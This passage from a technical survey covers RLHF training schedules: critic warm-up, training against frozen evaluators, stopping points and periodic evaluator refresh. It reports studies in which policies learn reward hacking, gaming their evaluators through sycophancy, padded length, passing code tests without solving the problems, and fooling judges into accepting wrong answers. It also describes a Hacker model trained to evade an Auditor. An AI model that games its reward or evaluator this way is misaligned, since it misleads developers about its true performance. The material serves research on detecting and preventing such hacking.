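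*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) traced a training failure to this bias. Developers often initialize the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score finished outputs and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. The critic's predictions therefore rise as the text gets longer, and each added token looks like an improvement. The earliest tokens have the most of these apparent improvements ahead of them, so their advantages are inflated the most. During training, the policy's outputs became much shorter and its accuracy on competition mathematics fell. The reward came from a rule that checked only the final answer, so it is unlikely that the reward itself caused the shortening by favoring short outputs.

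Their remedy has three steps:

1. Sample outputs from a fixed policy and train the critic to predict the final reward, with $\lambda = 1$.
2. Continue until the critic's loss and explained variance (defined below) settle.
3. Save the critic and start the real run from it.

After this pretraining, the outputs no longer collapsed. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a policy with 32 billion parameters scored 5.6% with plain PPO and 29.4% with pretraining. This comparison may not isolate the effect of the warm-up, because $\lambda$ may also have changed. On three of four measures, the second run's scores match those of a run that used $\lambda = 1$ for the policy as well.

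Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *VAPO*, a follow-up from the same company. They combined seven changes to PPO and removed them one at a time. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024. Without its 50-step critic warm-up, it collapsed in the same way as plain PPO and scored about 11. No other removal lowered the score as much.

Warm-up may help partly just by bringing the critic's predictions into the right range. Yuan and colleagues saw the loss fall quickly and then slowly, and they interpret the fast part as range adjustment and the slow part as learning which tokens help. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trained a model to operate phone apps, rewards lay between 0 and 1, but a randomly initialized critic could predict values outside that range, and the policy collapsed immediately. A 30-step warm-up prevented the collapse. Setting the critic's initial bias to 0.1,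 which takes no training, protected the policy about as well.

A warm-up also can't prevent problems that arise later. *EasyPPO* (Gonzalez, 2026) traces critic instability during the run to discarding outputs that hit the length limit and to letting prompts with very noisy rewards dominate the critic's updates. Fixing both problems gave better results than VAPO on coding, mathematics and search.

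### Fixed and measured endings

Yuan and colleagues compared three fixed lengths of critic pretraining by testing the policy after 100 steps of its own training. Accuracy was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suggest that the longest warm-up overfitted the critic, but the evidence is thin, because the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was nearly the same with 100 pretraining steps (63.3%) as with 150 (63.6%).

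A length that works in one project may be far too short in another. The usual way to check is explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G - V(s))}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}$$

A perfect critic has an EV of 1, and a constant prediction has an EV of 0. *Li²SAO* (2026) started updating the policy after a fixed 10 steps, when EV was still about −3 on a reasoning task and −5 on a task with tools. EV on the reasoning task reached zero by step 30. In exploratory runs for *T1* (2026), raising the critic's learning rate from 10 times the policy's to 20 times increased EV from −39 to 0.11.

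In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a 200-step critic warm-up by itself on two grid-world games and found that it made learning faster and steadier. Replacing the critic's prediction with the batch's average reward for the first 25 or 50 steps also helped, and the policy kept training during those steps. Their full method does this whenever a batch's explained variance is zero or below. Of the five thresholds they tested, from −0.2 to 0.2, zero worked best.

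Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, use a measured ending. Their method saves compute by cutting off responses that seem to be failing. It tracks how far the sampled tokens stray from the policy's most likely ones, and stops a response when this running measure $z_t$ passes a limit that depends on the critic:

$$z_t > \beta \cdot \max\big(V(s_t), \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small floor and $\beta$ sets how tolerant the rule is. An untrained critic would stop good responses, so the rule stays off during a warm-up. The warm-up ends when the critic's loss is below 0.5, or when the loss changes by less than 0.1 between steps for three steps in a row. If neither happens, it ends after 10% of the run (50 of 500 steps). Li and colleagues then gradually lower $\beta$ from a high value, so that the first cut-offs are rare. Their description doesn't mention freezing the policy,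 so the policy may still be updated during the warm-up.

Removing the warm-up lowered the score on AIME 2024 from 46.3% to 44.2%, below the 45.3% of ordinary PPO. That exam has only 30 questions, so a gap of two points is weak evidence. The ablation also doesn't compare ending the warm-up based on measurements with ending it at a fixed point. The absolute limit of 0.5 is easy to meet, because with rewards of 0 or 1, a critic that always predicts the average has a mean squared error of at most 0.25.

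*Limite 1B* (2026) tracked the critic's AUC, explained variance and loss on validation data during warm-up. The second phase converged within a few updates, but the developers continued the warm-up until update 501 because they expected a better critic to steady the policy's training.

Deciding when to end the evaluator's warm-up by measurement requires gold labels on held-out outputs from the starting policy. The evaluator's accuracy should reach a set minimum as well as a plateau, because an evaluator whose pairwise accuracy has levelled off at 55% isn't fit to train a policy. A time limit should also work differently from the one in ESPO. If the evaluator is still below the minimum when time runs out, the developer should collect more labels or use another evaluator instead of starting to train the policy. The validation set also has to be large enough that chance alone rarely triggers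 the plateau rule.

The critic studies provide evidence about stability but not about whether a policy will exploit its evaluator. Yuan and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero because a policy can't exploit their rule-based reward as it could a learned one. *Darwin Mobile Agent* used a language model as judge, but its warm-up trained the critic and left the judge unchanged. Explained variance wouldn't reveal exploitation either, because a critic can learn to predict the judge's scores perfectly even when the policy is exploiting the judge.

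### Training an auditor against an adversary

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does measure exploitation. Its method, ARA, is a far more demanding warm-up because it trains on the outputs of a model that searches for the evaluator's weaknesses. The reward model stays frozen throughout, and a separate model, the Auditor, learns to recognize responses that exploit it before the policy that the developers want to improve starts training.

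The Auditor is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and outputs a probability $A$ that a response is genuine. Its opponent, the Hacker, starts as a copy of the initial policy and is trained to score highly with the reward model while keeping $A$ high. Beigi and colleagues train the Auditor on preferred responses from the original preference data, which they check against task-specific measures, and on suspicious Hacker responses. They treat a Hacker response as suspicious when its reward is well above the preferred response's and its activations differ from the rejected response's in a different direction than the preferred response's do.

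This stage has its own schedule. For the first 200 steps, the Auditor gets one update for every five Hacker updates. After that it trains only when its average $A$ on recent Hacker responses exceeds 0.5, meaning that the Hacker is currently fooling it. Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train the actual policy on

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. Among high-reward responses, the average $A$ was 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, these averages would leave a genuine response about 79% of its reward and an exploit about 4%. The formula needs positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number raises it.

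Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploitation on three language models: agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy), excessive length, and passing code tests without solving the problem (gaming). These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training method | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Gaming (%) | Code solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
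| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| ODIN (separate length and quality scores) | 48.4 | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| InfoRM | 43.7 | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| Reward model ensemble | 49.8 | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Adv-RM (retrained on adversarial examples) | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker data | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
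| ARA | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The last two rows are the most informative pair because both use the Hacker's responses, so the extra data can't fully explain ARA's lead. The retrained reward model is also a kind of warmed-up evaluator, and it was exploited much less than the original was under plain PPO. However, that gain reflects both extra training and new data, and no control retrains the reward model on the same amount of ordinary data.

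No ablation removes the Auditor's training while keeping the Auditor in place. The one whose name suggests this only varies the length of the initial 200-step phase with regular updates. Without this phase, sycophancy was 40.5% and gaming 25.5%, but the Auditor still trained under the confidence rule from the first step. Doubling the phase to 400 steps changed little, with sycophancy at 36.1% and gaming at 19.0%.

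Another ablation bears more directly on whether the evaluator's initial reliability matters. Beigi and colleagues trained several Auditors with different methods of choosing examples of exploitation. The weakest had an average AUC of 0.58 and left sycophancy at 49.2% and gaming at 39.6%. The full version had an AUC of 0.82 and produced the results in the table. From the weakest to the full version, each increase in AUC came with a lower sycophancy rate. This supports waiting until an evaluator is reliable, though the ablation varied the training examples, not the length of the wait.

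The protection depends on what the Hacker found. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected excessive length well, and vice versa. Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.84 for an Auditor trained and tested on code.

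## Training against a frozen evaluator and knowing when to stop

The cheapest schedule after the warm-up is to freeze the evaluator and train only the policy until a chosen stopping point.

A frozen evaluator gives the policy a fixed target. An output that earns 0.8 at step 10 still earns 0.8 at step 1,000, so any rise in the average reward on the same prompts comes from a change in the policy. A changing evaluator makes training harder to tune. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which trained the policy and the evaluator together, used policy-gradient algorithms partly because they cope well with a changing reward. On the robotics tasks, it also had to adjust the setting that encourages exploration.

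Freezing the evaluator also saves money, because the developer pays for gold labels and an audit only once. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, explains that the company did not use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because retraining them adds cost and complexity and because policies exploit them in long runs.

Freezing an evaluator can protect it from bad data. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies agents in simulated environments whose observed reward includes a bonus for hacking. A reward model that kept learning from this reward would have learned the bonus, so one baseline froze the reward model after pretraining and kept training the policy. This worked where the reward model had already learned the true reward. Where it hadn't, as in a task called Absent Supervisor, the policy hacked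 the reward and collapsed.

As that collapse illustrates, the argument against freezing the evaluator is that nothing corrects its errors while the policy learns to find them. An audit covers only the outputs the policy was producing at the time.

### Early experiments with game-playing agents

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* includes an early test of training against a frozen evaluator, an ablation that collected every comparison at the start. The standard method spread its labels over the whole run at a gradually falling rate. Both used 700 simulated labels on the robotics tasks and about 5,500 on the Atari games, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the difference in their results.

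The version with only early labels performed poorly. The paper attributes this to the agent's changing behavior, which left the evaluator out of date. In Pong, the agent that avoided losing points sometimes played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The paper concludes that human feedback generally has to continue during training.

This comparison puts freezing the evaluator at a disadvantage, because the early labels described the behavior of an untrained agent, which looks nothing like skilled play. A language model, by contrast, usually already gives sensible answers when reinforcement learning starts.

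Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained an agent and a reward model together on each of nine games, with 500 labels at the start and 6,300 more during the run. They then froze the reward model from the best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent should have had an easier task, since its reward model had already learned from labels on competent play. But it did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained alongside their reward models. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose as the game score collapsed.

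The frozen evaluator was trained on plenty of labels, but none covered the new agent's exploits. In joint training, annotators can mark down an exploit as soon as it becomes common. Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in those runs, but found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the evaluator. An evaluator that works for one policy may therefore fail for another, even on the same task.

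### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Later studies often include a frozen evaluator only as a baseline, as *Cooper* does for comparison with joint updating. Wang focused on frozen judges and asked whether the speed and depth of exploitation depend on the judge's own ability or on how much more capable it is than the policy.

The two policies came from the Qwen2.5 family and the eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each judge gave a one-word verdict on whether a solution's final answer was correct, without reasoning first, and its calibrated confidence in "yes" was the reward. Wang trained each policy with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with 64 answers per step, no KL penalty, and two to four runs per pairing. For each judge and policy, Wang set a threshold that accepted 80% of correct answers at step 0, and then tracked the fooled fraction:

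$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR is the share of wrong answers that score above the threshold, and $\text{FPR}_0$ is its value at step 0. An $h$ of 0 means the judge is no worse than at the start, and an $h$ of 1 means it accepts every wrong answer.

The table shows acceptance and accuracy on 200 held-out problems at steps 0 and 150. The policy answered the problems greedily, always choosing its most likely next token.

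| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC at start | Answers accepted | True accuracy | Steps until $h = 0.3$ | $h$ in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 13 | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 14 | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 19 | 0.83 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 17 | 0.82 |
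| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 17 | 0.85 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 23 | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 49 | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | not logged | 61% → 47% | 18 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 17 | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.70 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 34 | 0.80 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 23 | 0.65 |
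| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 45 | 0.41 |

Acceptance rose in every pairing where Wang logged it, but accuracy stayed flat under the strongest judge and fell under weak ones. The largest average gain in accuracy at any check was 3.7 points, about one standard error with 200 problems. Small gains remain possible, because single runs gained as much as 8.5 points and Wang ran no test that could rule out a small effect.

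The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions. In one, the larger policy set up the problem correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it with a score of 0.82.

A developer watching accuracy on the training samples could easily have missed the problem, because that accuracy rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the smaller policy under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, it rose from 24% to 39%. During training the policy samples its answers at random, which makes them less accurate than its greedy answers. In the four pairings that Wang checked at step 50, most of the rise came from random samples concentrating on the answers the policy would already have given greedily. On held-out problems, the larger policy's sampled accuracy under the 3-billion-parameter judge had risen by 23 points,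 while its greedy accuracy had risen by 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

Wang tested the two explanations for exploitation on pairs of runs for which they predicted different outcomes. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached $h = 0.3$ against the 3-billion Qwen judge in 17 steps, while the 1.5-billion policy took 45 steps against the 7-billion one. If the judge's lead over the policy protected it, the smaller policy should have taken longer to fool its judge, because that judge had the larger lead. A second pair, with judges of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, differed in the same direction, at 14 and 23 steps.

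These results suggest that the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy, but 12 pairings are too few to settle the question. The correlation between the judge's lead and the final depth of exploitation (−0.30) could be due to chance, and neither the lead nor the judge's AUC clearly predicted the speed of exploitation. The one judge smaller than its policy showed no sign of an extra penalty for being smaller, but it came from a different model family and solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

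A judge's size is at best a rough guide to its reliability. Within each family the larger judge held up better, but the three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended anywhere from 0.37 to 0.85 against the same policy. Measuring AUC on the policy's own answers is safer than choosing a judge by size. Even the best judge, with an AUC of 0.89, didn't produce a detectable improvement. A judge that reasons before answering, or a run with a KL penalty, might do better, but Wang tested neither.

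### A frozen verifier that gives feedback but no reward

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, also trained a policy alongside a frozen evaluator, and their policy improved. They first trained the verifier to imitate a copy of itself that could see the reference solution, which makes errors much easier to find. They then froze it and trained the policy in a loop:

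1. The policy attempts a mathematics problem.
2. The verifier accepts or rejects the attempt and writes feedback.
3. After a rejection, the policy revises its solution using the feedback, and the verifier reads the new version.
4. The loop ends at the first acceptance or after a set number of rounds.
5. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the answer key.

The starting policy, with 8 billion parameters, had stopped improving under ordinary training on the answer key. After training in the loop, the accuracy of its first attempts, even without the verifier, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems that the original model had failed in all 32 attempts. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training brought no gain.

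The verifier's errors did so little harm because the reward doesn't come from the verifier. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns nothing, and the policy loses its chance to revise, whereas in Wang's runs a wrong answer that the judge accepts earns a high reward. Poor feedback can waste a round, but the policy can't gain by encouraging it. The verifier's errors affect what the policy learns from but don't change its objective.

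The verifier would still be risky as a source of reward. When Wu and Raghunathan ran the loop with an untrained verifier and no further training of the policy, the verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. For first attempts, the verifier's quality mattered less than the loop itself. Training with the policy as its own verifier raised first-attempt accuracy on the combined problems from 23.7% to 29.8%, while training with the specially trained verifier raised it to 31.2%.

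This design needs an answer key, so it can't replace a learned reward for tact or style. For tasks that have a key, it lets developers use an imperfect evaluator without rewarding the policy for exploiting it.

### A short window of learned reward

Where no answer key exists, developers can limit how long the policy trains on the learned reward. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that lasted 1,700 steps, with preference rewards only in the last 400. The developers warn that more steps on these rewards may lead to reward hacking. The paper's appendix describes a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

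The journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compares the model before and after the final stage. On two tests of general helpfulness, the model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 (AlpacaEval 2.0) and from 75.6 to 92.3 (Arena-Hard). Its mathematics score changed little, from 78.1 to 79.8 on AIME 2024, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. So the stage as a whole avoided the damage seen in the hacking run, though the first 1,300 steps may account for some of the gains.

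The helpfulness scores are weaker evidence than they seem because the tests partly measure what the model was trained to do. Both tests use a language model as judge, and DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on preferences that another model produced using Arena-Hard's prompt format. DeepSeek also reports no comparison of different window lengths, so 400 steps worked once but may not be the best length.

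In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar approach at Amazon for a model with 106 billion parameters. Their recipe has eight stages, and training on human-preference rewards comes last so that the policy has less time to exploit them. They order the stages by how easily the policy could exploit the reward, whether or not a language model supplies it. The instruction-following stage uses a model as judge, but it comes fourth because the policy could already do most of what the stage rewards. They saw no serious reward hacking in that stage.

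The preference stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 83.1% to 89.1% and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Of three search benchmarks measured before and after that stage, two barely changed and one fell from 54.0 to 51.4. Chang and colleagues note that putting the risky reward last doesn't protect earlier gains, because every stage updates the same parameters. They also say that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full ablations.

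A window length measured in steps doesn't transfer between projects. DeepSeek's 400 steps would have been far too many for Wang's smaller policy, which reached $h = 0.3$ in fewer than 15 steps against the weakest judges.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) proposes Dynalize, a method meant to make longer training safe without retraining the reward model. Periodically, a separate language model reads the policy's outputs and their scores, looks for bad behavior that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes penalties for it. A judge then applies these penalties to each output. Dynalize outperformed training on the reward model alone in clinical counseling and creative writing. However, because the penalties change during the run, the developer gives up the fixed target and single audit that made freezing attractive.

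### Choosing the stopping point

A plateau in the proxy reward is a poor signal to stop training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of reward hacking, points out that overoptimization may already have begun by then. Deciding when to stop requires gold labels, or at least a measure of quality that the policy isn't training on.

One way to find a stopping point is to run a pilot well past the expected peak, save checkpoints, and score them all. *ViCo* (2026), which trains models to write code that reproduces charts, doubled its usual training length to 2,000 steps and compared the reward with scores from GPT-4o. The two rose together, and the GPT-4o score fell only from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500, so *ViCo* recommends stopping between 1,000 and 1,500 steps. Its reward compares structured graphs, which may leave less to exploit than a neural judge's free-form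 rating would.

If the pilot does show a peak, it's better to stop slightly before it than slightly after. Under the formula of Gao and colleagues, let $d^*$ be the best distance from the starting policy (the square root of the KL divergence). Substituting $d = c\,d^*$ gives the share of the best possible gain that remains:

$$\frac{R_{\text{gold}}(c\,d^*)}{R_{\text{gold}}(d^*)} = c\,(1 - \log c)$$

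| KL divergence at stopping, relative to the best | Share of the best gain kept |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| Half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

Stopping at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence loses 15% of the gain, while stopping at four times the ideal loses 39%. This calculation applies only when the evaluator is good enough for the gold reward to rise at first.

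The pilot shows only roughly when to stop, so the main run still needs its own checks. In four of Wang's runs with the same policy and judge, $h$ reached 0.5 at steps 51, 88 and 90 in three runs and had not reached it by step 150 in the fourth. The checks also have to be frequent, because a first check at step 100 would have come after most of the policies had learned to fool their judges. Wang tested every 5 steps up to step 50 and every 10 after that. Automatic rules, like the one Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *EvalStop*, can act on such checks without a person watching.

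The checks should measure the policy's true performance as well as the judge's errors. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, $h$ passed 0.3 before accuracy on the training samples peaked, so a rising error rate alone doesn't mark the best stopping point. Accuracy on random samples can also mislead, so the developer should test the policy with the same sampling settings users will get. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also lists a label-free signal, the Cluster Separation Index, which detects outliers in a compressed internal representation. Like MOP, it can prompt an early labelled check.

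Picking the best of many checkpoints exaggerates the gain. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the developer tests each on a different set of 200 problems. Each measurement has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the highest of the 20 will on average be about 6.6 points too high. Using the same problems for every checkpoint reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. The developer should therefore test the chosen checkpoint and the starting policy on new problems. If the checkpoint doesn't beat the starting policy there, the developer should keep the starting policy and improve the evaluator before using it for more training.

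## Refreshing the evaluator at fixed intervals

Developers can train a policy for longer than a frozen evaluator allows by refreshing the evaluator. The simplest schedule is to refresh it after a set number of policy updates, new labels or weeks, without first checking whether it needs refreshing.

### One round of iterated RLHF

The usual form of this schedule is iterated RLHF. It starts from a supervised model, which is a language model fine-tuned on example answers, and repeats these steps:

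1. Sample two outputs per prompt from the latest policy.
2. Collect a gold judgment of which output is better.
3. Combine the new comparisons with all, some or none of the old ones.
4. Train a new evaluator on the combined set.
5. Return the policy to the supervised model, or keep the latest policy.
6. Train the policy against the new evaluator for a fixed number of steps.

The developer has to choose the interval, which old labels to keep and where the policy starts after each refresh. A short interval gives the policy less time to exploit each evaluator, but every refresh requires new labels and compute. Keeping all the labels makes each refresh take more compute than the last. If every round adds the same number of labels and trains a new evaluator on all of them, $K$ rounds take $(K+1)/2$ times as much evaluator training as a single run on the final set, or 4.5 times as much for eight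 rounds.

Before training on the new labels, the developer can also use them to check the old evaluator with little extra work. Measuring how often it agrees with the labels shows how outdated it had become by the end of the round.

Training described as "online" or "iterative" doesn't always involve refreshing the evaluator. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) sample new outputs from the policy in every round, but label all of them with a preference model they had trained beforehand on public datasets. Because the evaluator stays frozen, their results can't show what refreshing it achieves.

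### Early practice at Anthropic and Meta

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe an early use of iterated RLHF at Anthropic. They updated the reward model and the policy about once a week with new human comparisons, collected on several snapshots of the policy at once. They restarted the policy from the supervised model each round.

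They refreshed the reward model because, according to Chaudhari and colleagues, it became poorly calibrated at high scores. It had learned from the initial model's outputs, few of which deserved a high score. The policy had also moved far from the initial one. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from the same project in which the trained policy's responses were, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as likely under that policy as under the initial one.

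Meta gave a similar reason in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of chat models. A reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy starts producing new kinds of output, so Meta collected comparisons on the latest models before each new round. It collected the labels in weekly batches and held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The project collected about 1.4 million comparisons in total and produced five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

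Meta kept its older labels, along with public datasets of comparisons between other models' outputs. The public data didn't appear to hurt the reward models, and the developers thought the variety might make reward hacking harder.

Discarding old data did harm the policy. Most rounds trained the policy by rejection sampling, which generates several answers to a prompt and fine-tunes the policy on the one the reward model scores highest. Up to RLHF-V3, each round used only answers from the preceding version, and RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

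The effect of refreshing can't be isolated from Meta's results, because later versions also had more labels and more prompts, and the last one added PPO. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a smaller project with simulated agents that build towers on request. The researchers ran two rounds, each time adding the new labels to the old ones and training a new agent. They concluded that the best way to alternate training with data collection needed further research.

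### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Wolf and colleagues tested the main choices in a controlled setting. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human annotators. The policy had 410 million parameters and the evaluators had 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. Every method ran for four rounds, with eight random seeds in every setting except one, which used four seeds.

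After a single round of labelling, the gold score collapsed once the policy passed a KL divergence of about 200, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold score even at high KL divergence, regardless of which labels their evaluators were trained on. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all methods still overoptimized slightly.

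| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Pool all rounds | Best gold score, especially at KL 50–200 |
| | Sample from all rounds, keeping the total constant | Slightly better than the latest round alone |
| | Use the latest round only | Much better than a single round of RLHF |
| Evaluators | Use the latest only | About as good as combining them, at 70 million parameters |
| | Combine the scores or parameters of all evaluators so far | Little gain at 70 million; combined scores came close to pooled labels at 160 million |
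| Policy's start | Supervised model | Most reliable |
| | A blend of the previous start and the latest policy | Improved on average, but badly overoptimized runs didn't recover |
| | Latest policy | Overoptimized again in round two and didn't recover |

Using only the latest labels is the most informative way to judge whether refreshing works. With this approach, the round-four evaluator learned from as many comparisons as the round-one evaluator, yet its policy avoided the collapse. A larger training set can't explain that improvement, so it must matter which policy produced the labelled outputs.

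The further advantage of pooling may come only from the last pooled evaluator having four times as many labels. The first evaluator may also have been undertrained, since one round provided only about half the comparisons that the proxies of Gao and colleagues needed to beat chance. Wolf and colleagues didn't train an evaluator on four rounds' worth of labels from the starting policy, so their results don't show whether spreading labels over the run works better than collecting them all at the start.

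Restarting the policy throws away the training from earlier rounds, but it also removes any exploits the policy has learned. The policies that continued from their latest version began each round far from the supervised model. Their outputs had also become less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to compare. In rounds three and four, their mean gold score never rose above zero, even though their evaluators had improved.

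Wolf and colleagues also looked for disagreement between the proxy and gold rewards that average scores would hide. They rescaled each set of scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(\tilde r, \tilde r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(\tilde g, \tilde g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(\tilde r, \tilde g)]$$

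Here $\tilde r$ and $\tilde g$ are rescaled proxy and gold scores, and each average is over two independently drawn outputs. The function $k$ is near 1 for similar scores and near 0 for very different ones. An MMD of zero means the two distributions are identical.

In every round, MMD fell at first, as the policy's outputs came to resemble those the evaluator had learned from. It then rose at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round. So even a refreshed evaluator becomes stale if the policy trains against it for long enough.

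But MMD is a poor basis for a gate. It requires gold scores, yet it compares only the distributions of evaluator and gold scores, without pairing the two scores for each output. If the gold scores are spread symmetrically around their mean, an evaluator that ranks every output in reverse order can have an MMD of zero. Pairwise accuracy would reveal the error using the same gold scores.

More rounds may not make the process converge either. Ideally, the developer would reach an evaluator that stays the same when retrained on the results of training a policy against it. Theorems guarantee this when small changes in the evaluator cause only small changes in the policy's outputs, but Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO doesn't generally meet that condition.

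### Refresh intervals with equal numbers of labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared schedules at the same number of labels, which makes it easier to separate the benefit of timing from that of quantity. They trained 9-billion-parameter Gemma models at Google DeepMind. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human judgments, supplied up to 200,000 simulated choices, one per prompt, in batches of 64.

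| Method | Whose outputs receive labels | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy's | Train the evaluator once, then the policy |
| Periodic | The latest policy's, replaced every 400 batches | Retrain both from their original parameters, using all labels so far |
| Online | The current policy's | Adjust both after every batch |
| Information-directed | The current policy's, choosing the pair whose label the evaluator is least sure of | Adjust both after every batch |

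An interval of 400 batches is 25,600 labels, so the periodic method had time for only seven full intervals.

All three methods with fresh labels outperformed the offline one, as measured by how often the simulator preferred their answers to the starting policy's. Asghari and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout the offline method's policy training and kept the best one, so its lower score isn't the result of training for too long.

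The information-directed method saved the most labels, matching offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. That tenfold saving comes from both frequent refreshes and a better choice of outputs to label, so a developer who only adds periodic refreshes shouldn't expect it. The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but it does so by extending fitted curves to five times the largest number of labels in the experiment.

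Frequent refreshing didn't prevent collapse by itself. Earlier versions of the online method improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply, even though the evaluator was trained on the current policy's outputs after every batch. Stopping earlier or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse final results. Asghari and colleagues found that a small change to the policy update worked better.

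Their update compares two outputs, $y$ and $y'$, and changes the probability of $y$ in proportion to

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the annotator prefers $y$. Without $\varepsilon$, the signals for the two outputs cancel. If $p$ is 0.8, for example, the better output gets +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. Adding a small positive $\varepsilon$, which the paper calls an affirmative nudge, raises both signals slightly. With an illustrative $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25. The nudge stopped the collapse without a lower learning rate. Since it leaves the evaluator's training alone, a late collapse isn't proof that the evaluator was stale.

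Asghari and colleagues write that periodic refreshes help more at shorter intervals, but that retraining both models from scratch that often takes too much compute. The online method adjusts the existing models instead. Ye and Benton's fixed-interval procedure likewise fine-tunes the evaluator during the run.

### Reweighting old labels

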